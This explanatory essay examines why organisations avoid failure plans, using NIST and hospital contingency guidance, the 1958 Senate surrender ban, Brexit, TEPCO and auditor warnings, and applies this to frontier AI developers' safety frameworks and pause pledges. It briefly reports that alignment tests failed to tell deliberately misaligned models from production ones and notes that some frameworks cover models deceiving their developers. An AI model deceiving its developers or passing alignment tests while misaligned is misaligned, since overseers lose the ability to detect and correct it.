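# Why institutions avoid planning for their own failure, and what AI developers plan to do if alignment fails or a rival gets ahead

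## What a plan for one's own failure is

A failure plan is a written plan for what an organisation will do if its own strategy, method or business fails. A political party can have one for losing an election, a drug company for a medicine that doesn't work, and a bank for its own collapse. Such plans are less common than plans for fires, storms and power cuts, for political, psychological, economic and legal reasons. This gap matters a good deal for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because they are competing over a technology that several of them call dangerous, and they admit that their methods for making it safe are unfinished.

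A failure plan sets out what an organisation will do if its own work fails. Much of what organisations call preparing for failure is prevention or preparation for outside hazards. A drug company with a single promising medicine, for example, runs small trials before large ones to catch a bad compound early. This is prevention, because it lowers the odds of failure. The company also keeps a generator beside the freezers in case the power goes out. This is preparation for an outside hazard, because a power cut would affect every company in the street and wouldn't reflect on anyone's judgement. A failure plan would settle what the company does with its staff, factory and remaining money if the medicine fails its final trial. A company can run excellent trials and have a reliable generator without having such a plan.

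Official guidance on emergencies mostly concerns keeping an organisation running. *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010), published by the US standards institute NIST, sets out how US government agencies should get their computer systems through a disruption. It sorts plans into eight types, including plans for relocating a data centre, responding to a cyberattack and evacuating a building. In all eight, the organisation's mission is a given, and the aim is to protect or resume it. That is reasonable for computer systems, but anyone planning for their own institution's failure has to use the method without that assumption, because the mission itself may be what failed.

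An organisation can fail in at least three ways. It can lose to a rival, as a candidate loses an election or a phone maker loses its customers. The decisive event then happens inside another organisation, perhaps in secret, so the loser may learn of it late. An organisation's method can also turn out not to work, even without a rival. The evidence for this usually comes from the organisation's own tests, run by people who hope the method will pass. Finally, the organisation itself can end. Regulators make large banks write resolution plans, or living wills, for this case, but these are hard to carry out because the bank is losing the money and staff it needs to do so.

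### Six parts of a usable plan

NIST did not write its guide for failed strategies, so the yardstick used here is home-made. It has six parts, each with a basis in the guide:

1. Trigger: the observation that sets the plan going.
2. Action: what people then do, and in what order.
3. Authority: who may start the plan, and who stands in for that person.
4. Means: the money, staff and equipment, available beforehand.
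5. End condition: how everyone knows that the plan is over.
6. Rehearsal: practice before anyone needs the plan.

NIST wants the criteria for activating the plan to be written down. They can include the extent of the damage, how much the mission depends on the system, or an outage likely to last longer than the organisation can bear. The plan starts once any one criterion is met, so nobody has to argue at the time about whether things are bad enough. Such criteria are harder to write for a strategy than for a server. A flooded machine room is obvious, but a strategy seldom fails at a particular hour, so its owners have to choose a numerical threshold or a test on a set date in advance and agree to be bound by it.

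The plan should set out the action as a complete procedure that staff who do not know the system can follow, so "Reassess our approach" would be too vague. NIST's sample procedure for recovering a single file from a backup tape has six steps and includes logging the date and time the tape arrives.

According to the guide, a single individual should have the power to activate the plan, and the plan should identify a successor. This individual is typically a senior manager, and a senior official also decides how much to spend and how much risk to accept. That is sensible for a computer outage, but when a strategy is failing, the senior official is often the person who chose it and has the most to lose by admitting it has failed.

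NIST's list of means ranges from labour hours and testing to pens and paper. Buying replacement equipment only when it is needed costs less but adds a delay for shipping and setup. Storing spares lets recovery start sooner, but they tie up money and can become obsolete. In a failure plan, the equivalent of stored spares would be a cash reserve, or a second line of research maintained while the first still looks good, and both are easy to cut from a budget.

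When the system is running again, staff test it, declare operations normal, formally deactivate the plan and write a report on what went wrong. After a strategy fails, there may be no normal operations to return to, so the plan's end condition has to specify either the evidence that would justify starting again or what a completed withdrawal looks like. Without that, a temporary halt can continue for no reason or end as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

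NIST accepts a tabletop discussion as rehearsal for a low-impact system, but for a high-impact one it expects a full-scale exercise in which the system moves to its alternate site. It also recommends that staff train at least once a year, ideally until they can do their part without the plan in front of them.

### A hospital without its records

A small example is a hospital losing access to its electronic patient records. *Contingency Planning* (2025), a self-assessment guide from ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, starts by acknowledging that this will happen to every provider that uses such records.

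ONC recommends a written policy on when staff should declare a downtime and who is in charge on the clinical side and on the technical side. This covers the trigger and the authority, but it puts two people in charge, whereas NIST wants one person to have the power to activate the plan. A hospital would benefit from writing down which of the two decides. The action is to switch to paper, with temporary numbers for new patients, and then to a backup computer site, ideally before the outage has lasted two hours.

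ONC recommends that each patient care area keep enough paper forms for at least eight hours, and that a large round-the-clock organisation have a backup site more than 50 miles away that it can bring up in less than eight hours. Organisations should also keep two days of generator fuel on site. Staff need a way to reach one another, such as a mobile-phone call tree, because email may have gone down with the records. Once the system returns, clinicians are told, and staff enter the paper records into the computer. ONC also recommends an unannounced drill at least once a year, because many organisations probably employ people who don't know how to work on paper.

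The hospital's plan has all six parts, but it deals with a mild failure. The electronic records are down for some hours, an older way of keeping them still exists, and nobody's career depends on denying the outage. The plan would be of little help if the board concluded that the whole electronic system had been a mistake, because it assumes the computers will come back.

### The terms for AI

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or computing power. The standard therefore rises as the best models improve, and a company that doesn't improve its own models can drop out of the group. This is one reason falling behind counts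 as failure for these developers.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend and accept human oversight, but definitions vary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, without specifying whose. Nobody has solved alignment. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes industry leaders who say so, including one who concedes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". It also reports that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. This is a problem for anyone writing a failure plan, because developers would have to rely on such tests to decide when to activate the plan.

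A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Bengio and colleagues note that these frameworks typically consist of if-then commitments, under which the company takes a certain measure if a model reaches a certain level. This is close to a failure plan in form, but many frameworks have little substance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve of them and found the commitments so vague that outsiders can hardly predict what a company would decide or check whether it kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the current median.

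METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks as of December 2025. Of the other eight signatories, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework, while IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

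The twelve do not include every important developer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to June 2026, covers nine leading companies, four of which (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) had no published framework. California's law on frontier AI, in force since 1 January 2026, now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework on their websites, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The documents also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. Revision is not a fault in itself, and NIST also calls for regular review of contingency plans, but it becomes a problem if a company moves a trigger just as it gets close to reaching it.

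A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. One example is the point at which a model could give a person with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. The frameworks most often address biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and only some address a model that deceives its own developers. So a threshold mostly detects that a model has become powerful, which can happen whether or not the alignment method has failed. Another difficulty, described in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), is that one company's safeguards do less good if other companies have nothing comparable.

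A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models until stated safeguards are in place. In December 2025 METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting release in nine. Those counts are now out of date, because the Future of Life Institute reports that by the following summer Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause that many companies would enter together. Of the six parts, such a pause has an action, but the institute points out that nobody has defined its trigger, its end condition or who would have the authority to adjudicate.

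Two failures matter most for these developers. One is that the alignment approach does not work, so the company's models do not reliably do what it intends and more of the same training does not fix them. The other is that a rival, possibly a less careful one, gets ahead, even though the company's own models may behave well. A company could face both at once, and the obvious responses conflict. A developer whose alignment method has failed would have to slow down to gain time. Yet Pistillo and colleagues report that the companies expect an early advantage could compound into a lasting lead once models help to build their successors. A plan for failed alignment that leaves out competitors is therefore likely to fail the first time it is used.

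## Why admitting that one might lose is punished

People who learn that an organisation has a plan for failing often conclude that it expects to fail. Rivals, voters, lenders and neighbours can act on that conclusion before anything has gone wrong. So the leaders of a sound organisation may have good reason not to write such a plan, or even to forbid one. The United States Senate voted for such a ban in August 1958, and it is still law.

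### The surrender debate of 1958

That August, Thomas R. Phillips, a retired brigadier general and the military analyst of the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, reported that three non-profit research agencies working for the Defense Department were studying whether the United States could survive an all-out nuclear attack and keep fighting. One of them, he wrote, was looking at when surrender would be wiser than continuing a war already lost. American Diplomacy's *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* recounts that Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri put the article into the Congressional Record on 8 August. Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force with presidential ambitions, was less interested in surrender itself than in showing that President Eisenhower had let the country's defences run down.

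Within a week the senators were arguing about little except surrender. Newspapers reported that Eisenhower was furious and had ordered a thorough search of the Pentagon for the study. His defence secretary assured him that nobody was planning to surrender and that the work was only theoretical. Richard Russell, a Georgia Democrat, then offered an amendment to a spending bill. The amendment would bar the use of federal money to study or plan "when and how or in what circumstances" the government should surrender the country to a foreign power. It would also bar the use of federal money to pay the salary of any official who proposed or commissioned such work.

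Many people in Washington took Phillips to mean *Strategic Surrender*, a new book by Paul Kecskemeti of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force. The book was an odd target. According to Amrine's (1958) magazine review, also titled *Strategic Surrender*, 184 of the book's 258 pages deal with the surrenders of France, Italy, Germany and Japan in the Second World War. RAND stated that the book never discussed a hypothetical American surrender. Thirteen pages are about the future, and in one passage Kecskemeti considers a country that could destroy an enemy's forces with its first strike, so that the enemy might give up without a fight. He did not name America or Russia in that passage.

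Kecskemeti mainly argued that surrender is a bargain in which winner and loser agree to skip the last round of fighting. The loser still has something to offer because the winner would otherwise have to fight that round. After Hitler's death, for example, Admiral Dönitz's caretaker government fought on against the Russians while German units surrendered readily to the British and Americans. By Kecskemeti's count, this let 2.5 to 3 million German soldiers and civilians escape the Soviet advance. A country that expects to win its wars can use this knowledge too, and the Defense Department defended the book as research into what might make America's enemies surrender.

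Somebody probably was studying an American surrender, as a small part of a larger job, though the matter is less clear than the later accounts suggest. *American Diplomacy* concludes that Russell was fixing a problem that didn't really exist. But in *More About Strategic Surrender*, a letter to the magazine that had run the review, Phillips explained that he had never meant the RAND book. He meant a study that belonged to another agency, which he had not named because he heard about the study in an interview on the agency's general way of working. The magazine's editors, who had earlier denied that the study existed, accepted his correction. A Pentagon official had also told senators that one part of a wider study covered the conditions in which either side might have to surrender. The question was reasonable to study, given that another of the agencies estimated that a nuclear attack would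 kill anywhere from 15 million to 90 million Americans.

The facts had little effect on the debate. The Republican leader, William Knowland, told the Senate that there was no government-sponsored surrender study. Russell replied that he had no objection to research on surrenders as far back as Attila the Hun, but the public needed to know that its government would not consider an American surrender even as a theoretical exercise. Styles Bridges of New Hampshire wanted the government to dismiss anyone who had taken part in such a study and compared their work to Communist brainwashing.

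Senators Alexander Smith of New Jersey and Chapman Revercomb of West Virginia said that a vote against the amendment would look like a willingness to discuss terms of surrender, while a vote for it would imply that somebody in the government had been planning a surrender. Homer Capehart of Indiana compared their position to being asked whether you still beat your wife. John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky thought the amendment showed a lack of faith in the country's own officials, and wondered whether it would have applied to the surrender of Corregidor, the American fortress in the Philippines that fell in 1942.

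Several senators who disliked the amendment voted for it anyway. Frank Lausche of Ohio said he wished nobody had offered it, but that withdrawing it would do more harm than good. It passed by 88 votes to 2, with six senators absent, in a dispute that Time called "the year's silliest issue". Fear of blame probably explains much of the margin. Senators who voted yes shared any embarrassment with 87 others, whereas a senator who voted no could expect to be criticised for it at the next election.

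The amendment became law on 27 August 1958 as section 1602 of an appropriations act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 85-766*). It covers money from "this (or any other) Act", so the ban did not expire with that year's budget. The editors of the US Code have since moved it from section 407 of title 50 to section 3328 (U.S. Code, *50 U.S.C. § 407*), where it remained as of April 2026 (U.S. Code, *Study or Plan of Surrender; Use of Appropriations*). According to American Diplomacy, the law is inconsequential, but that is hard to check because a study that an official decided not to propose leaves no record.

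### What observers infer from a plan

Economists would call the senators' problem a signalling problem. Observers can't see directly how strong an organisation is, so they judge it by its actions, which its leaders choose with those observers in mind. An example with invented numbers shows how much a plan can harm the organisation that makes it.

Suppose there are 100 organisations, and observers know that 20 of them are weak, in the sense of being likely to fail, but not which 20. The weak ones have more reason to plan for failure, so 80 per cent of them do it, against 30 per cent of the strong ones. That gives 16 weak organisations with a plan and 24 strong ones. Somebody who discovers that an organisation has a plan is therefore looking at one of 40, of which 16 are weak. As a formula:

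P(weak, given a plan) = (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.16 ÷ 0.40 = 40%

The discovery doubles the observer's estimate from 20 to 40 per cent. The observer's reasoning is sound, yet most of the organisations with plans, 24 out of 40, are strong.

The penalty is larger than a doubling, because observers also learn from the absence of a plan. Of the sixty organisations without one, only four, or about 7 per cent, are weak. A manager who writes a plan that outsiders will see therefore makes the organisation look 40 per cent likely to be weak, rather than 7 per cent. For a strong organisation that borrows money or needs votes, looking stronger may easily be worth more than having the plan.

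Suspicion of organisations that plan for failure can grow as managers respond to it. Suppose some strong organisations drop their plans to avoid suspicion, so that the share of strong organisations with plans falls from 30 to 10 per cent. Now 8 strong organisations and 16 weak ones have plans, and an organisation with a plan has a 67 per cent chance of being weak. The strong ones that still plan look worse than before and have more reason to stop. As they stop, the weak ones stand out and have a reason to hide or abandon their own plans. If every organisation ends up without a plan, observers can again say only that each has a 20 per cent chance of being weak, and all 100 are unprepared.

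If every organisation must plan, the estimate also stays at 20 per cent, because having a plan does not distinguish the weak from the strong when all 100 have one. This is the main argument for making such plans compulsory. A ban like Russell's protects reputations just as well, since nobody can infer anything from the lack of a plan when plans are forbidden, but it leaves the country without any plans.

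All of this depends on strong and weak organisations planning for failure at different rates. If they plan equally often, outsiders learn nothing about an organisation's strength from its having a plan, which is why a hospital can practise for the loss of its computer records without alarming its patients. It also depends on outsiders finding out about the plan. A plan that stays secret doesn't harm its owner's reputation, so much depends on how likely it is to leak.

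### The British government and the 2016 referendum

The British government campaigned to remain in the European Union before the referendum of 23 June 2016. It did not instruct departments to prepare for a vote to leave, mainly because it feared leaks. The exceptions were the Treasury and the Bank of England, which planned for turmoil in the financial markets.

Two weeks after the vote, the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, explained this to MPs on the Foreign Affairs Committee (*Foreign Policy Developments July 2016*, 2016). He said ministers had discussed the question before the campaign and decided against planning, so the lack of a plan was "not an oversight". If departments had prepared evidence on the consequences of leaving and it had become public, he said, people would have seen it as an unwarranted intervention in the campaign.

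Global Government Forum's *UK cabinet secretaries defend pre-vote Brexit planning* (2016) reports that the prime minister, David Cameron, had feared that serious planning would leak, and that officials did what "confidential thinking" they could under a ministerial ban. City AM's hostile commentary *Whitehall shames itself with lack of Leave plan* argued that political strategists saw any admission of planning as an admission that Brexit was possible. Sir Ivan Rogers, Britain's ambassador to the EU at the time, later told the UK Parliament that he did not think there was any record of a systematic discussion about whether to plan. If Hammond was also right, ministers settled the matter without leaving much on paper, as people worried about leaks might well do.

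Oliver Letwin, the minister left to organise the preparations, gave some idea of the consequences at a Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, published as *Implications of Leaving the EU for UK's role in the World* (2016). Twelve days after the vote, he could not yet say how many people his new unit would need. The EU had handled trade negotiations for its members, so Britain lacked experienced negotiators and had only begun to work out how to recruit them. Officials were starting to list the tariffs and other barriers that each industry might face, and to write papers on the options for police co-operation and science funding.

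Letwin's defence was that leaving could mean many different things and that only the next prime minister could choose among them. Cameron had resigned after the result, so a strategy written for him would have been useless. The committee's chair, Crispin Blunt, answered that Cameron had promised throughout the campaign to stay on, which means nobody could have used this argument when ministers made the decision. The defence also doesn't cover most of the work Letwin described. Civil servants could have begun listing tariffs and looking for trade negotiators months earlier without a strategy.

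Hammond argued, somewhat more convincingly, that the outcome depended on 27 other governments whose positions nobody could know in advance. He also pointed out that, before the vote, the government had published papers on the exit procedure and alternatives to membership. These would have saved some time, although he said their main purpose was to inform the referendum debate.

Two pieces of planning went ahead without scandal, and both fit the arithmetic above. Letwin said that the Treasury and the Bank of England had made it clear beforehand that they were preparing for market trouble, and their plan worked. People presumably expect a central bank to prepare for a shock whichever way a vote goes. British officials also prepare for a change of government before every general election, and Blunt remarked that none of this ever leaks. A leak would hardly embarrass the government of the day,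 because the preparation is routine. The head of the Foreign Office, Sir Simon McDonald, replied that an election was different because it might bring in a completely new government, but that difference does little to justify not planning before a referendum.

The Foreign Affairs Committee concluded in *Equipping the Government for Brexit* (20 July 2016) that the decision not to instruct departments to plan for a Leave vote amounted to "gross negligence" (Foster, *Brexit*, 2016). It also held that the decision had worsened the uncertainty after the referendum (May, *UK Government 'negligent' for not preparing for Brexit, MPs say*, 2016). A joint parliamentary committee criticised the government's defence review for leaving out the security implications of a Leave vote. It concluded that ministers had put political interests above national security (Civil Service World, *Lack of post-Brexit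 defence planning put politics over security, says committee*).

Another committee recommended that civil servants prepare for both outcomes of any future referendum. The UK Government's *Government Response to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee Report* (2017) rejected this. Ministers did not accept that they should have planned for both outcomes, and they left future decisions to the government of the day. A future government that hopes to win a referendum will therefore have the same reason to avoid planning for defeat.

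### TEPCO before Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors melted down after the tsunami of 11 March 2011. Severe-accident measures are equipment and procedures for accidents worse than a plant's design allows for, such as extra ways to power and cool a reactor when the normal ones have failed. A company that installs them concedes that its main protections might fail.

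In October 2012 TEPCO admitted in *Fundamental Policy for the Reform of TEPCO Nuclear Power Organization* that it could have done more before the Fukushima accident. It said it had held back because its people worried that new safety measures would convince the plants' neighbours that the existing ones were inadequate, and would strengthen the anti-nuclear movement. They also feared having to shut reactors down until the new measures were ready.

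TEPCO faced almost exactly this signalling problem. Japan's regulators had long left severe-accident measures largely up to the companies, so a company that added more of them would have stood out. TEPCO had also told the public for years that its plants were safe, so each improvement raised the question of what had been wrong before.

The admission deserves some weight because it went against TEPCO's interest. A few months earlier, the company's own investigation had stressed that the tsunami was beyond anything TEPCO had expected. But the company badly needed to show that it was reforming, and fear of alarming the neighbours may sound better than reluctance to spend money. Probably both the fear and the reluctance played a part.

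### Do warnings of failure cause failure?

Managers who keep quiet about weakness usually believe that admitting it would do damage. Company accounts can be used to test this belief, because auditors sometimes have to make the admission on a company's behalf. An auditor who has substantial doubt that a company can stay in business, typically over the next year, must say so in the audit report. Managers dread this "going-concern warning" because banks and suppliers who read it may withdraw their credit and so cause the bankruptcy that the auditor was worried about.

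Auditors often fail to warn that a company may go under. *Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty* (Carson, Fargher and colleagues, 2013), a review of the research, found that 40 to 50 per cent of American companies that went bankrupt had received no such warning in their last audit report. The opposite error is also common, as 80 to 90 per cent of companies that get a warning survive the following year. Some missing warnings must be honest mistakes, because companies can collapse suddenly or conceal their losses. But a company pays its auditor and can replace it, which gives the auditor a reason to delay a warning.

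It is harder to tell whether the warning itself causes bankruptcy. Companies that receive warnings fail more often than those that don't, but they were in worse shape to begin with. Researchers therefore compare companies whose finances looked equally bad, and their results differ. *Ethical Behaviour in the U.K. Audit Profession* (Citron and Taffler, 2001) found no sign that a warning made failure more likely in Britain, while *Going-Concern Opinions, Auditor Switching, and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Effect* (Vanstraelen, 2003) found that it did in Belgium. *Prediction versus Inducement and the Informational Efficiency of Going Concern Opinions* (Gerakos, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) used American data to try to separate the failures that warnings predict from those they cause, and concluded that warnings do cause some failures but that the effect is small.

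Even that small effect could be an overestimate, because auditors see private records that researchers don't. A warning may reflect bad news that is missing from the published figures and would have made the company fail anyway. However, Menon and Williams (2010), in *Investor Reaction to Going Concern Audit Reports*, found that share prices fall after a warning, and fall further when the auditor mentions difficulty in raising finance.

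So an auditor's warning does harm a company, but usually by lowering its share price or making its credit more expensive, and only occasionally by causing it to fail. A failure plan should do less harm, because plenty of healthy organisations might write one, whereas an auditor's warning is an expert's judgement that a particular company is in trouble now.

### When silence makes sense

Russell was angry, but he also made an argument. He told the Senate that he knew of no nation that had won a war after entering it with a plan for its own surrender. This is weak historical evidence, since governments would keep such plans secret and Russell could hardly have known how many winners had one. But the more serious point behind it is that an enemy who believes you will give in under pressure has a reason to apply pressure.

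In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain in a bargain by giving up some of their own options. If two trucks loaded with dynamite meet on a road wide enough for only one, and one driver plainly cannot reverse, the other will back up to avoid a collision. Similarly, an army that burns the bridge behind it has to stand and fight, and an enemy who sees this may decide not to attack. On this view, a plan for retreat may tempt the enemy to attack because it leaves the army an option other than fighting.

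The tactic works only if the other side sees the commitment, believes it, and can still back down. If both drivers have disabled their reverse gears, both die. A commitment is also useless against something that makes no decisions.

Russell's amendment did not meet these conditions well. It banned the study of surrender but left surrender itself as available as before, so in Schelling's terms the bridge was still there. A Soviet planner might have concluded that Americans would hold out a little longer because retreat would be chaotic, but that is a weak deterrent compared with the harm of having no plan in a lost war. Phillips quotes an Air Force general who reckoned that if a surprise attack destroyed three-quarters of the American bomber force, the United States would from then on lose ten cities for each Soviet one, but would have something to bargain with for as long as it could still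 resist. Without an existing plan, a president in that position would have very little time to work out terms.

Sometimes a failure plan strengthens a bargaining position. In March 2017 the British government was about to negotiate its exit from the EU and said it would walk away from a bad deal. The Foreign Affairs Committee looked for evidence of serious planning for leaving without a deal and found none, as Regulation Tomorrow (2017) reports. The committee had condemned the same omission eight months earlier, and warned that repeating it would be "a serious dereliction of duty". It added that the government had even more reason to plan if it meant its threat. The other side is unlikely to believe a threat to walk away if doing so would be a disaster nobody has prepared for. So even when a rival is watching, an institution should want its plan known if the plan would make it easier to hold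 out, and silence is useful only if the plan would make it easier to give in.

The argument for silence loses its force when resolve cannot reduce the danger. TEPCO's confidence reassured people living near the plant but had no effect on the height of the tsunami. The referendum is a mixed case. Until the polls closed, a leaked plan for losing might have changed some votes, so ministers had a reason not to make one. The next morning, that reason was gone and they had no plan. A secret plan would have served them better, if they could have trusted their departments to keep it secret.

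AI developers face both kinds of danger. A rival that learns about a developer's plan for falling behind can react, perhaps by speeding up, so the developer may have reason to keep parts of that plan private. An alignment failure involves no such opponent, because a model does not become safer when its developer sounds confident. A developer that stays silent about that possibility can only be managing the impressions of investors, customers and regulators, as TEPCO did with its neighbours.

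## Why people inside an organisation stop considering failure

Even an organisation with no outsiders to impress might have no failure plan, because its members may never seriously consider that they could fail. Part of the reason is ordinary optimism, which people show even about tasks as small as a school essay. Fear also makes people less likely to consider failure, and so can working with colleagues who all depend on the same project.

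### Optimism about one's own work

The planning fallacy is people's belief that their own project will go to plan, even though they know that most similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) measured it in 37 psychology students in Canada who were close to finishing their honours theses. Each student gave a best estimate of when they would submit, and also estimated when they would finish if everything went as well, or as badly, as it possibly could.

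On average, the students expected to take 33.9 days and took 55.5. Their worst-case forecasts averaged 48.6 days, about a week less than they took, although with so few students a gap of that size could be due to chance. Fewer than half finished by their own worst-case date. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the real delay was longer.

The worst-case forecast matters most for failure planning. When these students tried to imagine everything going wrong, their forecasts were close to what normally happens. An organisation that plans for its "worst case" may likewise be preparing for a typical outcome.

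In a later experiment, Buehler and his co-authors asked students to think aloud while they predicted when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71 per cent of their thoughts concerned how they would do the work, 3 per cent what might go wrong, and 1 per cent problems they had had before. When asked, the students remembered missing earlier targets, but they tended to blame causes that were outside their control, temporary and specific to each occasion, which gave them no reason to change the new forecast.

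The optimism disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their past experience to the prediction. It also disappeared when people predicted how long somebody else would take, and these observers overestimated the time instead. So the people doing a job are probably the wrong ones to estimate its chances of success, at least without help.

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo distinguished between an inside and an outside view of a project. Someone taking the inside view looks at the project itself and imagines the steps to its completion, while someone taking the outside view asks how similar projects turned out. Most people take the inside view without noticing, because they think of their own problem as unique.

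In a passage quoted on the web page *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, Kahneman recalls working in 1976 with a team that was writing a course on decision making for Israeli high schools. He asked everyone to write down how many months the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert said, with some discomfort, that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Nobody disputed these figures or proposed stopping. The team dropped the subject and finished the course about eight years later.

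### Fear, and what it does to organisations

The team members in that meeting believed the bad news and then ignored it, which optimism doesn't fully explain. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann described this kind of behaviour in their 1977 book *Decision Making*. They argued that people who receive a warning ask whether carrying on is dangerous, whether changing course is dangerous, and whether they can realistically hope to find something better. People who see danger both ways and no hope of a better option turn to what Janis and Mann called defensive avoidance. They put the decision off, leave it to somebody else, or talk up what they are already doing.

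Managers avoid thinking about failure because they have no good response to it, and avoiding the subject keeps them from developing one. A failure plan could break this cycle, since even a poor option makes failure easier to face, but the plan would have to exist before the warning arrives.

People seem to resist bad news most when it is about themselves. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) reviews experiments in which people received evidence of how their intelligence ranked against others'. They gave too little weight to bad results, and some paid not to learn their exact score. The bias disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so that a low rank was not evidence of low intelligence. This may be one reason organisations plan for storms more readily than for a failed strategy.

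Fear can also change how a whole organisation works. In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued from earlier research that people under threat take in less information and fall back on what they know best, while control moves to a few people at the top. They called this threat rigidity. It can be the right response to a familiar danger, as when a fire crew does what it has practised. But if the organisation is in trouble because its usual method has stopped working, its leaders will apply that method harder and hear from fewer people who doubt it.

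Staff may stop voicing their doubts. In 2000, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken described "organisational silence", in which most employees keep their concerns about problems to themselves. They traced it partly to managers who fear criticism and believe that managers know best, that employees are mainly out for themselves, and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers make decisions without asking employees for their opinions. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is useless or risky. The managers then hear no objections and assume that employees agree.

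Both accounts are theories based on other people's studies, so they describe plausible mechanisms but don't show how common these are. They do help explain why formal planning exercises often leave out failure too. Many large companies prepare for a range of outcomes using scenarios, stories about how the world might look some years ahead. Paul Schoemaker, a scholar of scenario planning, used the term "taboo scenarios" for the futures that managers will not discuss. A team can work through an oil shock and a recession but leave out the possibility that its main product was a mistake, and the finished set of scenarios will still look complete to anyone who didn't take part.

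### How denial spreads through a group

These accounts don't explain why a group of intelligent people with the same facts sometimes faces them and sometimes doesn't. Roland Bénabou, an economist at Princeton, built a mathematical model of this, in which denial can spread even though nobody has private information, copies anyone else or gets punished for dissent.

The members of a group are working on a joint project. Each decides whether to put in effort, which counts as 1, or to stay out, which counts as 0. Effort has a cost, and each member eventually receives:

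payoff = θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

Here θ (theta) is the value of the project, and 1 − α is the extent to which a member's result depends on colleagues. All members see the same news before they start. With probability q, the news is good and the project is worth θ_H. Otherwise, the news is bad and the project is worth only θ_L. The odds make effort worthwhile for a member who has heard nothing, but not for one who is sure the news is bad.

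A member who has seen bad news about a project can accept it and stop, or deny it and carry on. Denial means forgetting the news or explaining it away. It is appealing because people feel hope or dread while they wait for the results, and denial makes the wait more pleasant. Bénabou uses s for the weight they put on those feelings. The drawback is that a member in denial wastes effort on a bad project.

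Colleagues affect this choice through θ_L, which measures the value of carrying on after bad news compared with stopping. In an invented example, ten people share the results equally, so α is 0.1 and 1 − α is 0.9, and θ_L is −10, so carrying on does real damage. If the other nine accept the news, they stop, and a member who also accepts it expects a payoff of 0. If the other nine are in denial, they carry on, and a member who accepts the news expects 0.9 × (−10) = −9. The others' denial makes the truth much more painful to face and so makes denial more attractive, an effect Bénabou calls Mutually Assured Delusion.

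The effect reverses when θ_L is positive. If it is +2, the project is disappointing but extra work still benefits everyone somewhat. Nine colleagues in denial then give the tenth member 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 instead of 0. This makes the truth easier to bear, so the tenth member has less reason to deny it. Bénabou's examples include a losing sports team and bank staff who keep making safe loans in a mild recession. He contrasts them with the staff of a bank that keeps buying risky mortgages as warnings mount.

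The central condition tells us when a group can get stuck in denial:

(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

The left side is the gap between a good project and a bad one, multiplied by the chance of bad news. Bénabou treats this as a member's temptation to deny bad news, regardless of what colleagues do. The right side is the harm that colleagues in denial do to a member. If the harm is larger, for some values of s the group has two stable outcomes. Either everyone faces the bad news or everyone denies it, and no member gains by acting differently from the rest.

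If θ_H is 10 and q is 0.8 in the example, the left side is 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the right side is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the condition holds. If the disutility of effort is 0.3 and that of denial is close to zero, both outcomes are possible when s is between about 0.09 and 0.13. This is a mild weakness, since these people value the pleasure of hoping at roughly a tenth of the result itself. In a looser group, where only 0.3 of a member's result depends on the others, the right side falls to 3 and the condition fails. Each value of s then leads to a single outcome.

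Denial is most likely in a close group with a lot to lose and no easy way to leave, such as staff whose savings, reputation and specialised skills all depend on one company. Depending on the numbers, worse news can shock a group out of denial or push a realistic group into it.

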